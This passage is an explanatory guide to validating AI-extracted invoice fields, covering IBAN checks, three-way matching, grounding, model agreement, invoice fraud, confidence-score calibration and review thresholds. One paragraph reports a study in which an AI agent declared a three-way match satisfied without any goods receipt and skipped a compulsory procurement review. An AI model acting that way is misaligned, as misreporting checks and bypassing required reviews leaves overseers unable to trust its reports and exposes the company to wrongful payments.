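Rounding also causes false failures. Suppose an invoice has three lines of 10.10 each, taxed at 25%. The tax on each line is 2.525, which rounds to 2.53, so the tax for the three lines is 7.59. The tax on the sum of 30.30 is 7.58, which makes the total 37.88. If the supplier prints the tax from the lines and the total from the sum, the figures are off by one cent even though the software read them all correctly. eConnect's *Peppol BIS Billing V3*, a vendor's documentation, tells senders to show such a difference as a separate rounding amount. The recipient of a scanned invoice cannot change the invoice,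 so they have to allow for a difference of a few cents.

A tolerance that is too wide lets real errors pass. With a tolerance of 2%, a total of 1,250.00 could be misread as 1,260.00 and still pass, because the check allows a difference of 25.00. On an invoice for 100,000.00, the same tolerance would allow an error of 2,000.00. A fixed allowance of a few cents is better for checking sums. A percentage makes more sense for comparing an invoiced price with the ordered price, but a supplier who learns the limit can overcharge by just under that amount every month.

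### Checking an account number

An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits after the country code. ISO's *Financial services — International bank account number (IBAN)* (2020) is the standard that covers them. The guide *iban check digits* uses the British number GB29NWBK60161331926819 as an example:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives NWBK60161331926819GB29.
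2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, which gives 2332112060161331926819161129.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1.

$$2332112060161331926819161129 \bmod 97 = 1$$

If the software misreads the 8 as a 3, the remainder is 81 and the number fails. Because 97 is prime, the test catches any error in one digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. A number with several random errors still passes about one time in 97. The software should also check the length and layout, which differ by country. SWIFT's *IBAN Registry* (2024) lists them.

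A remainder of 1 does not show that the account exists or that it belongs to the supplier. If an invoice lists two accounts and the model picks the wrong one, that account number still passes the test.

### Matching the invoice with other records

A duplicate check compares the supplier and invoice number with those of earlier invoices. The number alone may not identify an invoice, and OpenPeppol requires a correction to include the original invoice's date if its number is not unique. A looser test checks for the same supplier, date and total under a different invoice number. It can find a duplicate whose number the software misread, but it will also flag invoices for two genuine deliveries on the same day for the same amount, so a match should only prompt a clerk to review the invoices.

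A three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, the warehouse's record of what arrived. Suppose the 1,250.00 invoice is for 100 chair covers, and the warehouse rejects eight as damaged.

| | Order | Receipt | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 100 | 92 accepted | 100 |
| Price each | 10.00 | – | 10.00 |
| Net amount | 1,000.00 | 920.00 at the ordered price | 1,000.00 |

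The invoice matches the order exactly, but the company owes only 920.00 plus 230.00 tax, or 1,150.00. It should hold the invoice and ask for a credit note for 100.00.

If the warehouse first records 100 covers and subtracts the damaged ones a day later, a match on the first day would pass. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for AI agents, the agent has to match six invoices line by line, and one receipt changes during the task because of rejected units. A company can reduce the risk by repeating the match just before payment.

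Software can also report a three-way match that it never made. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that handled an invoice for $45,000. The agent saw that the order had the same amount and an "approved" status, and declared the three-way match satisfied without mentioning a receipt. It also skipped a compulsory review by the procurement department, because its instructions still gave the old threshold of $50,000 instead of the current $25,000. The match should require a receipt number, and someone has to keep the agent's instructions up to date.

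### Finding the value on the page

Grounding, which means checking an extracted value against the source document, can expose a value that the model invented. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* describes a check that searches the document for the exact text, then for similar text in case the formatting differs. The check also looks for the value near a label such as "Amount Due:".

Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models do not return word positions, and concluded that workflows that need this evidence require specialised extraction services. Jin and colleagues instead find the position separately, using optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image into text, to list every word with its coordinates. Their software then looks for words that match the extracted value in its common form.

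A short value such as "10" can appear in many places on an invoice, as a quantity, a price or part of a date. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, divides the strength of a match by the number of equally good matches, so a perfect match in four places counts as 0.25. Jin and colleagues also look at the nearest label, first to the left on the same line and then above.

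A value that doesn't appear in the source document is suspect, but it isn't always wrong. The model may have correctly calculated a due date from "payable within 30 days", or the OCR software may have missed a faint number. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) describes another cause, found in a system that extracts loan conditions from American companies' annual reports. Four models correctly extracted the same condition from a sentence that ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and header in the middle of the sentence, so the grounding check could not match the quotations to the text and deleted all four results. Sending ungrounded values to a person is safer than deleting them automatically.

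Grounding helps separate correct values from incorrect ones. In Gurram's test on 13,859 receipt fields, grounded values were correct about 35 percentage points more often than ungrounded ones. Only 49% of all fields were correct and 61% were grounded, which implies that about 63% of grounded values and 28% of ungrounded values were correct.

More than a third of the grounded values were therefore wrong. Jin and colleagues had similar results on the DocILE invoices, where their models got only about half of the fields right. For one model, 85.4% of the values were on the page, so at least a third of all its values were text from the page that was incomplete or in the wrong field.

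A typical example is entering a net amount of 1,000.00 as the gross total. An exact search finds that number on the page. Only its position next to "Subtotal" or a sum that doesn't add up shows that it is the wrong amount.

Grounding also depends on the model's input. Gurram's model received only the OCR text, not the image. If OCR turns 1,250.00 into 7,250.00, such a model will repeat the error, and a search of the same OCR text will find a match.

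### Comparing two models

A company can have a second model extract the same fields and send any disagreement to a person. Agreement looks like good evidence that a value is correct, because each field has one correct reading and many possible wrong ones. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) argues that text recognition models converge on the correct reading but make different errors.

*VERDICT* (2026) found that agreement between programs that read drawings of chemical structures was a strong sign of a correct reading. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the number of programs that agreed scored 0.916 at separating right from wrong readings, compared with 0.666 for one program's own confidence. Accepting a reading when at least two programs agreed gave 81.7% coverage, but 11.2% of the accepted readings were wrong, which is still much too high an error rate for paying invoices.

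Agreement between repeated answers from the same model is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to difficult science questions. For GPT-4.1, an old model, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of the answers agreed.

The value of a second model depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim:

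$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the first model also gets wrong every claim that the second does.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the risk at the imaginary company. If two models each get 3% of the 100,000 monthly fields wrong, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 90 fields. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, both would be wrong on about 820. Some of those would still show up as disagreements, because the two wrong values can differ.

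Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. However, this result is based on only 17 problems.

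These figures probably overstate the problem for account numbers, because an account number has far more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question. But Kumar attributes extraction errors mainly to the document, and a smudged 8 that looks like a 3 can cause both models to make the same error.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families, such as Qwen and Gemma, did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. With one method of reading answers from the models' internal states, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly.

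In Gun's study, the closest to document processing, four models searched 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits in loan conditions. Of 140 sampled reports where all four models found a limit, 138 did contain one. Where all four found none, about 5% of the reports still contained one.

Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules that the models shared. In five cases the software had not given the models the relevant passage, and in eight the prompt had not covered that kind of condition. The other three came from the rules that checked the models' output, including the one that deleted the sentence that ran across a page break.

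When two models extract the same value, it is less likely that either has made an error of its own. Their agreement is only weak evidence against errors in the scan, OCR text or prompt that both used. A company can make the comparison more useful by writing a separate prompt for the second model and, if the first model reads OCR text, giving the second the page image.

### Forged invoices and changed bank details

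These checks can confirm that the software read the invoice correctly, but not that the invoice is genuine. Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for 1,250.00 and replaces only the bank account number. The required fields are present, the amounts add up, and the fraudster's IBAN passes the checksum test. The account number appears on the page, and two models extract the same number. If the supplier has delivered the goods and the copy arrives before the real invoice, it also passes the three-way match and the duplicate check.

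The comparison with the supplier file can still catch this forgery, because the account number is different. An anomaly detector may flag it too. But a changed account is not proof of fraud. OpenPeppol's standard covers factoring, in which a supplier assigns an invoice to a finance company, and the invoice then names that company and its account. A fraudster can put the same kind of statement on a forged invoice. OpenPeppol leaves it to the buyer's internal controls to verify invoices.

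The clerk therefore has to call the supplier on a number the company had before the change, for example from the original contract. The telephone number on the suspicious invoice may belong to the fraudster, and so may the email address used to announce the new account. Even a reply to the supplier's usual email address is unsafe if someone has broken into the mailbox. The clerk should ask the supplier to state the new account number, because a busy person may simply say yes to a number the clerk reads out.

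The supplier file needs the same protection. If a fraudster first persuades a clerk to update the account number in the file, the forged invoice will match it. The fraudster may also change the telephone number a few weeks before changing the account. The file should therefore keep old contact details with the dates of any changes, and the clerk should confirm a new account number by calling a telephone number the company has already used successfully.

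## How well confidence scores predict errors

Most automatic checks return a pass or a failure, but a confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1. The imaginary company can therefore rank its 100,000 monthly fields by score and give reviewers the most doubtful ones. The score estimates only whether a field was read correctly, so a correctly read account number on a forged invoice should still score high.

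### Where the scores come from

A language model writes a value in tokens, short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for each one. Software can average the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score with almost no extra computation. But the probabilities describe how well the text fits what the model received, and Kumar notes that a model can copy garbled OCR text with high probability. Some vendors also withhold these probabilities. Neither GPT-5's nor Gemini 3 Pro's interface returned them when Goh and Mueller (2026) tested the models in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

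A simpler method, which works with any model, is to ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with each value. The reliability of these scores varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both since superseded, scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

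Software can also send a model the same request several times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of answers that agree as a confidence score. Five answers cost about five times as much as one.

The last main source is a separate, smaller model trained on past extractions that people have marked as right or wrong. It can combine all the signals above with facts about the document, such as the sharpness of the scan. It needs labelled examples, which a company may not have when it starts.

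Goh and Mueller's method needs no labels because a general-purpose language model checks the output. Their software calls the model five times with different instructions, some to rate the whole output and some to rate each field, and averages the results. On four datasets, this ranked errors better than token probabilities or a single request to double-check. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which offers the method, and write that it lets teams handle only 1% to 5% of cases by hand. In their own test data, reviewing 5% of documents would leave most of those with errors unreviewed, because even the best model got at least one field wrong in 23% to 60% of documents.

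An invoice also needs a score of its own if the company accepts or rejects it as a whole. Suppose nine fields score 0.99 and the bank account number scores 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.90, which hides the low score. Goh and Mueller use the harmonic mean, which is 0.52 here, as one part of their document score. A cautious company could use the lowest field score, 0.10.

### Ranking and calibration

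AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks outputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

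Calibration is the agreement between scores and results: of outputs scored 0.9, about 90% are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the outputs into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\bigr|$$

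A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as five fields are enough to show:

| Field | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 0.99 | Yes |
| Total | 0.98 | Yes |
| Due date | 0.97 | Yes |
| Supplier name | 0.96 | No |
| Bank account number | 0.95 | No |

Every correct field scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.97 and only 60% of the fields are correct, so the calibration error, with all five fields in one group, is the difference of 0.37. A company that read the scores as probabilities and accepted every field scoring 0.95 or higher would expect at most 5% of them to be wrong, but the actual error rate would be 40%.

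Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but fail to separate correct fields from wrong ones. If 60% of fields were correct and every field scored 0.60, calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would be 0.5 and the company couldn't use the scores to choose which fields to review.

Bad calibration is the easier fault to repair. The company checks a sample of fields and replaces each score with the share of fields at that level that were correct. This leaves the ranking almost unchanged, so it cannot fix a score that ranks badly. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* gives a medical example of five models for predicting deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but two were clearly miscalibrated. One overestimated the risk in parts of the range and the other underestimated it.

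### The OCBC study

In September 2026, Jin and colleagues at OCBC compared the confidence signals of two vision-language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a trained score. The models read each page as an image and extracted fields from documents in three public collections: 500 real invoices from DocILE, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA, and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. Each model stated a confidence for every value, and the researchers queried it five times per document to measure agreement among its answers.

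Their own score combines 34 signals of three kinds:

- Eleven perception signals concern whether the text is legible and the model read it correctly. They include the sharpness of the image around the value, the height of the characters, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, the difference from the OCR text, and the model's stated confidence.
- Fifteen layout signals concern whether the value is where that field normally appears. The software reduces each page to a 32-by-32 grid of squares with and without text and finds the 50 past pages with the most similar grids. It then compares the value's position, measured from the nearest label, with the position of the same field on those pages.
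- Eight validation signals come from rules on formats, sums and check digits, and from whether the other vision-language model extracted the same value.

A gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the signals into one probability. When the two vision-language models disagree, the software keeps the value with the higher probability.

On one payment document, Gemini returned the paying company as the billed customer with a stated confidence of 99%, while Qwen returned the right customer with 95%. The combined score was 0.95 for the right name and only 0.15 for the wrong one, because the wrong name was in the letterhead, where a billing name rarely appears.

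The ranges below cover the two models, and each coverage figure is the highest that kept the accepted error rate at or below the target.

| | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields counted as correct | 51.7–53.8% | 60.2–63.9% | 63.3–63.7% |
| AUROC, agreement of five answers | 0.660–0.728 | 0.544–0.605 | 0.560–0.629 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.702–0.736 | 0.597–0.614 | 0.550–0.597 |
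| AUROC, combined score, one model | 0.908–0.911 | 0.990–0.996 | 0.921–0.934 |
| AUROC, combined score, both models | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Coverage at 5% error, stated confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–1.5% |
| Coverage at 5% error, combined score, both models | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| Coverage at 10% error, stated confidence | 0.1–1.6% | 0.1–7.0% | 0.1–2.9% |
| Coverage at 10% error, combined score, both models | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

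Jin and colleagues summarise this as a rise in AUROC from 0.54–0.74 to 0.90–0.99. They also write that the models' own signals were sometimes worse than chance, but the lowest figure, 0.54, is slightly better than chance. The improvement is large on all three collections, and the practical difference is even larger, because with stated confidence alone a person would have had to review nearly every field.

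However, the baseline may be unusually weak. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, and the researchers had turned off reasoning in both models. A stronger model might state its confidence more accurately, though multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how it would do on invoices.

Coverage also depends on how many values the model extracts correctly, which was only about 52% to 64% under the study's strict matching rules. If a share $a$ of values is correct and the error target is $e$, even a perfect ranking of one model's values cannot give coverage above $a/(1-e)$. For Qwen on FATURA at a 10% target, the limit is 60.2% ÷ 0.9, or 66.9%. The combined score gave 66.3% coverage, so only better extraction could add much. On DocILE, the limit for Qwen was 57.4% and coverage was 39.3%, so a better score would have helped. A second model raises the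 limit because it can supply the right value when the first is wrong.

A 10% error target is much too loose for payments. If the imaginary company accepted 49.4% of its fields at that target, it could have up to 4,940 errors each month, compared with 3,000 if it accepted every field at its assumed 3% error rate. At the 5% target, it would accept 28,100 fields with up to 1,405 errors. The study has no results for the stricter targets that a company with fairly accurate extraction needs.

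The score is less reliable on unfamiliar layouts. The number of similar past pages influenced the score most, and when there are none, the software relies on where the field usually appears across all documents. Jin and colleagues consider this a mild limitation because banks receive the same forms repeatedly, so a new form becomes familiar after a few copies. That is reasonable for a bank's standard forms, but a company that adds new suppliers every week would have to send many more fields for review.

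The combined score also comes with reason codes. For each field, the software uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each signal raised or lowered the score. A reviewer can then see whether the two models disagreed, the value was unusually far from its label, or the reading differed from the OCR text. Jin and colleagues argue that a bank often cannot accept an automated approval that nobody can explain.

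Layout signals accounted for 49% of the total influence on the score, perception signals for 39%, and validation signals for the rest. A disagreement between models is a more useful reason for a clerk than "few similar layouts", because it provides two values to compare with the page, while the layout reason doesn't indicate what might be wrong.

### ExtractConf

ExtractConf is a June 2026 system by Kumar of Perfios, an Indian company that makes software for financial institutions. It uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to read each document in two ways. In the Hunter call, the model has to fill in a list of fields, and in the Mapper call, it scans the document and reports the values that stand out. Hunter tends to produce invented values for missing fields, while Mapper tends to miss inconspicuous values, so a disagreement between them suggests an error.

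A gradient-boosted model combines 40 signals from the two calls, the OCR software, the image and the positions of the text. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields from DocILE and tested it on 267 others.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement of five answers | 0.744 |
| Model trained on detailed token statistics | 0.880 |
| Model trained on OCR signals | 0.896 |
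| All signals except those from Mapper | 0.911 |
| Full ExtractConf | 0.928 |

Token probabilities predict errors much better when a trained model uses their minimum, their spread and the type of field than when they are simply averaged. Signals from the OCR software were slightly better predictors, which fits Kumar's view that most errors start with the document.

ExtractConf's confidence scores ranked outputs well but were initially poorly calibrated. Recalibration cut their expected calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034, while AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.926.

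The 99.1% accuracy in Kumar's top confidence band is encouraging but is based on very little data. One error in 111 fields would give that figure, and a band of that size would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%. The band's actual size is unknown because the 80% coverage Kumar reports cannot be right.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Suppose a stamp covers part of an invoice total and the model reads 1,250.00 as 7,250.00. Asking the model again changes the random choices it makes while writing, but the stamp is still there. If the model returns 7,250.00 with a probability of 98% each time, there is a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance that five answers all contain the same error and get a perfect agreement score of 1.

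This helps explain why agreement did so poorly in both studies. Jin and colleagues found that agreement was slightly worse than stated confidence on two of the three collections, even though it required extra calls. Five answers also allow only a few different agreement scores, too few for fine ranking.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked older models quiz questions, repeated each question 15 times, and separated the errors that a model made every time from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, which is slightly worse than chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

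A more consistent model is therefore not always more accurate. Ding found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers to difficult science questions agreed with each other more than its smaller version's did (89% against 82%), but GPT-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

Reasoning before answering also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so the benefit of majority voting hardly changed. But someone who sees five matching answers has less reason to trust them than if the model's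 errors were independent.

In the same experiment, a high token probability for the smaller model's answer predicted that the answer was correct when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on. A company that switches reasoning on to improve extraction could therefore make its existing confidence score misleading.

Checking with a different model can help predict errors, even though models share many of them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated. In the OCBC study, using both models raised DocILE coverage at 5% error from about 21% to 28%.

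### Testing a score on the company's own documents

Vendors often describe their scores as probabilities. According to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a field scored 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. Microsoft also explains that for custom models the field score reflects confidence in the value's position, and advises customers to check the text-recognition score too. Newer versions include word scores in the field score, so the meaning of 0.95 can change with a software update.

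How well a confidence score predicts errors can also change with the documents. Researchers at the AI company Quantiphi measured this in *VERDICT* (not the chemistry study of the same name). They trained a confidence score on DocILE and another collection of business documents, then applied it to two kinds of form that were not in the training data. The table shows what happened when they accepted every value that scored at least 0.90.

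| Documents | AUROC | Errors among all fields | Coverage | Errors among accepted fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 0.940 | 40.0% | 45% | 5.5% |
| Shareholding notices | 0.611 | 22.8% | 34% | 18.1% |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 0.783 | 13.6% | 16% | 2.3% |

The threshold barely helped on the shareholding notices. The company would have reviewed two thirds of the fields, and the error rate among the accepted values would still have been close to that of the whole set. On the registrations, the accepted values were accurate, but there were few of them.

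A modest number of local labels can recover much of the lost performance, at least for some scores. The Quantiphi researchers also had a score for whether the software had located the value correctly on the page. Further training on about 120 labelled fields from the new forms raised that score's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. Kumar applied ExtractConf to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining and got an AUROC of 0.858. Recalibrating it on labelled receipts reduced its calibration error from 0.237 to 0.025.

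A company that measures AUROC on its own documents also needs to check coverage and the error rate among accepted fields. In one of Quantiphi's tests, an untrained model found the right location for only 1.9% of values, yet its location score had an AUROC of 0.980 and almost perfect calibration because the score was correctly low for nearly every value. A system using that score would have accepted about 1% of the fields.

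In its *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026), Microsoft tells customers to set a confidence threshold for each field and recalibrate the thresholds whenever they switch extraction models. Microsoft found that the quality of its confidence scores dropped significantly with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which a company might choose because they are cheaper.

For the imaginary company, a random sample of 1,000 fields would contain about 30 errors, or three for each of the ten field names if errors are evenly spread. Three errors are far too few to judge how well the score predicts errors in bank account numbers. Checking 2,000 account numbers would find about 60 errors and, at thirty seconds each, take roughly 17 hours.

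The sample should include fields that the software would accept. If the company tests only on fields that reviewers have already corrected, it will miss the errors with high confidence scores. It should also keep all invoices from some suppliers out of the training data, so that the test includes layouts that were not used in training.

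## Setting the threshold for automatic acceptance

A company can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the errors it prevents. This method suits everyday errors that the company can put a price on. For errors that it has promised an auditor or regulator to keep rare, it can instead fix the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted fields, then find the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit.

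### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a field is correct, taken from a calibrated score. If the software accepts the field, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. A review prevents only the share of that loss that the reviewer catches, so it is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\times\text{catch rate}\times\text{error cost} > \text{review cost}$$

Solving for p gives the threshold below which a field should go to a person:

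$$p < 1-\frac{\text{review cost}}{\text{catch rate}\times\text{error cost}}$$

Suppose a review costs €2, which is three minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour, and reviewers catch 75% of errors. Sorting out a wrong supplier name later might cost €150, and a payment to the wrong account might cost €5,000.

| Cost of an error | Review fields scoring below |
|---|---|
| €2.67 or less | None, because a review costs more than it saves |
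| €150 | 98.2% |
| €5,000 | 99.95% |

The estimated cost of an error should account for later checks that might catch it. If the comparison with the supplier file stops nine out of ten misread account numbers before payment, the expected cost falls from €5,000 to €500, and the threshold falls to about 99.5%. Once a clerk has the invoice open, checking one more field takes perhaps thirty seconds, or €0.33, which raises the threshold for a €150 error from 98.2% to 99.7%.

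The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every score, and that they add no errors of their own. The last assumption matters most at high scores, where nearly every field is already correct and reviewers are left with few errors to fix but many correct values they could change by mistake. If reviewers wrongly change one correct value in 1,000, the threshold for a €5,000 error drops from 99.95% to 99.81%, above which review costs more than it saves.

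Lonkar derives a similar rule but assumes that a field has a fixed chance of being wrong after review, whatever its score. If that chance is 1%, no field scoring above 99% is worth reviewing, however expensive the error. This version suits tedious work in which reviewers make mistakes of their own, while the catch-rate version is better if reviewers mainly miss the software's errors.

A threshold of 99.95% is also very hard to verify. Lonkar calculates that a company must check about 2,995 independent fields and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. For the 0.053% limit that the €5,000 error requires, the same formula gives about 5,600 fields. A match with the supplier file is therefore probably a better reason to skip the review of an account number than a very high score.

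### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule can recommend more reviews than the staff can do. Lonkar adds this limit in an objective for the whole workflow, which chooses the threshold t that minimises

$$J(t)=E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\}\,\ell_A+\mathbf{1}\{\text{reviewed}\}\,(\ell_H+\lambda C_H)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the loss from an accepted document, $\ell_H$ is the loss that remains after a review, $C_H$ is the cost of the review, and λ sets how heavily review effort counts relative to remaining errors. The threshold must also keep the share of documents sent to review within what the staff can handle, and keep the error rate for each critical field type below its own limit, even at the upper end of its margin of error.

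Suppose the imaginary company's clerks have 250 hours a month for reviews. At three minutes each, they can check 5,000 fields, but the cost rule selects 8,000. They should check the 5,000 fields where a review saves the most on average, rather than the 5,000 with the lowest scores. Reviewing a supplier name with a score of 80% saves an average of 0.20 × 0.75 × €150, or €22.50. Reviewing an account number with a score of 99% saves 0.01 × 0.75 × €5,000, or €37.50.

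The company can prioritise reviews correctly by raising the review cost in the formula until the queue fits the reviewers' capacity. If that requires a notional cost of €20, the thresholds fall to 82.2% for the €150 error and 99.5% for the €5,000 error. Because €20 is well above the real cost of €2, additional reviewers would pay for themselves.

Sometimes no threshold satisfies both constraints. According to Lonkar, the system then does not qualify for automatic processing, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test results. The company can instead hire reviewers, improve the extraction, or automate fewer kinds of document.

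The earlier ceiling on coverage can reveal some of these conflicts before anyone builds a score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, writes it as the minimum share of fields that must go to review:

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here μ is the share of all fields that are wrong, and α is the limit on that share among accepted fields. With 3% of its fields wrong and a limit of 0.5%, the company must review at least 2.5% of them, or about 2,500 fields a month, even with a perfect ranking. Because its ranking will probably be imperfect, a company with time for 2,600 reviews should not expect to meet the limit.

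### From fields to whole documents

Ten fields per invoice is close to typical. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of 1,777 documents, has a median of 11. With 1% of fields wrong instead of the 3% assumed earlier, and errors still independent, the share of fully correct invoices is

$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$$

About 956 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices would then contain an error. To get 99% of invoices fully correct, the company would need an error rate of about 0.1% per field.

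Test results show the same gap between accuracy on fields and accuracy on whole documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) tested systems on 100 generated documents designed to be difficult, and the best system extracted only 61% of them without error. For 84% of the documents, at least one of the three leading systems made no errors. Ordinary invoices are easier, but a company that pays whole invoices should still ask a vendor what share of documents its system extracts without error.

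Coverage shrinks in the same way. If the software accepts 80% of fields and its decisions are independent, it accepts all ten fields on only about 11% of invoices (0.8¹⁰). A clerk would have to open the other 89%, so a vendor's claim of 80% automation can be accurate for fields but badly misleading about the clerk's workload.

The same number of errors affects fewer invoices when the errors cluster on bad scans. If the 1,000 wrong fields a month always came two to an invoice, 500 invoices would contain an error instead of 956. Clustering also means that when one field fails, the others on that invoice are more likely to be wrong, so the clerk has a reason to check the whole invoice.

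Clustering makes a test sample less informative, however. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful size of a sample. For m fields per document and a correlation ρ between their errors, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten fields per invoice and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,000 fields from 200 invoices provide about as much evidence as 1,050 independent fields. Checking one field on each of 2,000 invoices avoids this problem, although invoices from the same supplier can still share errors.

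### Choosing a threshold from past documents

The cost rule looks at each field separately, while an error limit applies to all accepted fields together. A field that scores just above 98.2% has a 1.8% chance of being wrong, but most accepted fields score higher, so the accepted error rate is lower than 1.8%. To find the threshold that matches a given limit, a company can use past documents:

1. Draw a random sample of documents and have clerks record the correct values.
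2. Set some of the documents aside for a final test.
3. For each candidate threshold, count how many of the remaining fields the software would accept and how many of those are wrong.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit, then test it once on the documents set aside.

In the third step, the raw error rate is slightly too optimistic because the sample is finite. The add-one rule, which Gurram describes as the standard approach, corrects for this by counting the next, unseen field as if the software had accepted it and got it wrong:

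$$\frac{1+\text{wrong accepted fields}}{1+\text{accepted fields}}\le\text{limit}$$

With 199 accepted fields and a limit of 5%, at most nine may be wrong, because 10 divided by 200 is exactly 5%. An invented sample shows how the search works:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Add-one error rate | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99 | 2 | 3 ÷ 100 = 3.0% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 199 | 9 | 10 ÷ 200 = 5.0% | Yes |
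| 0.90 | 299 | 17 | 18 ÷ 300 = 6.0% | No |
| 0.85 | 399 | 25 | 26 ÷ 400 = 6.5% | No |

The company would choose a threshold of 0.95. The rule also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no errors, a set needs at least 19 accepted fields to meet a 5% limit and at least 999 to meet a 0.1% limit.

Mistakes in the clerks' labels can matter as much as the formula. *VAREX* estimates that its reference values are about 98.5% accurate, even after automated checks and a manual review of 428 flagged documents. If 1.5% of the company's labels were wrong, a flawless extraction system would appear to exceed a 1% error limit. These mistakes usually make the threshold too strict, because a wrong label is unlikely to match a wrong extraction. The company can reduce them with little extra work by having a second clerk check each high-scoring field that the first clerk marked as wrong.

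### Average and certified limits

The add-one rule is meant to keep the error rate within the limit on average. If many companies each drew their own sample and applied the rule, their accepted error rates would average about 5% or less, but any one company's rate could be 7%.

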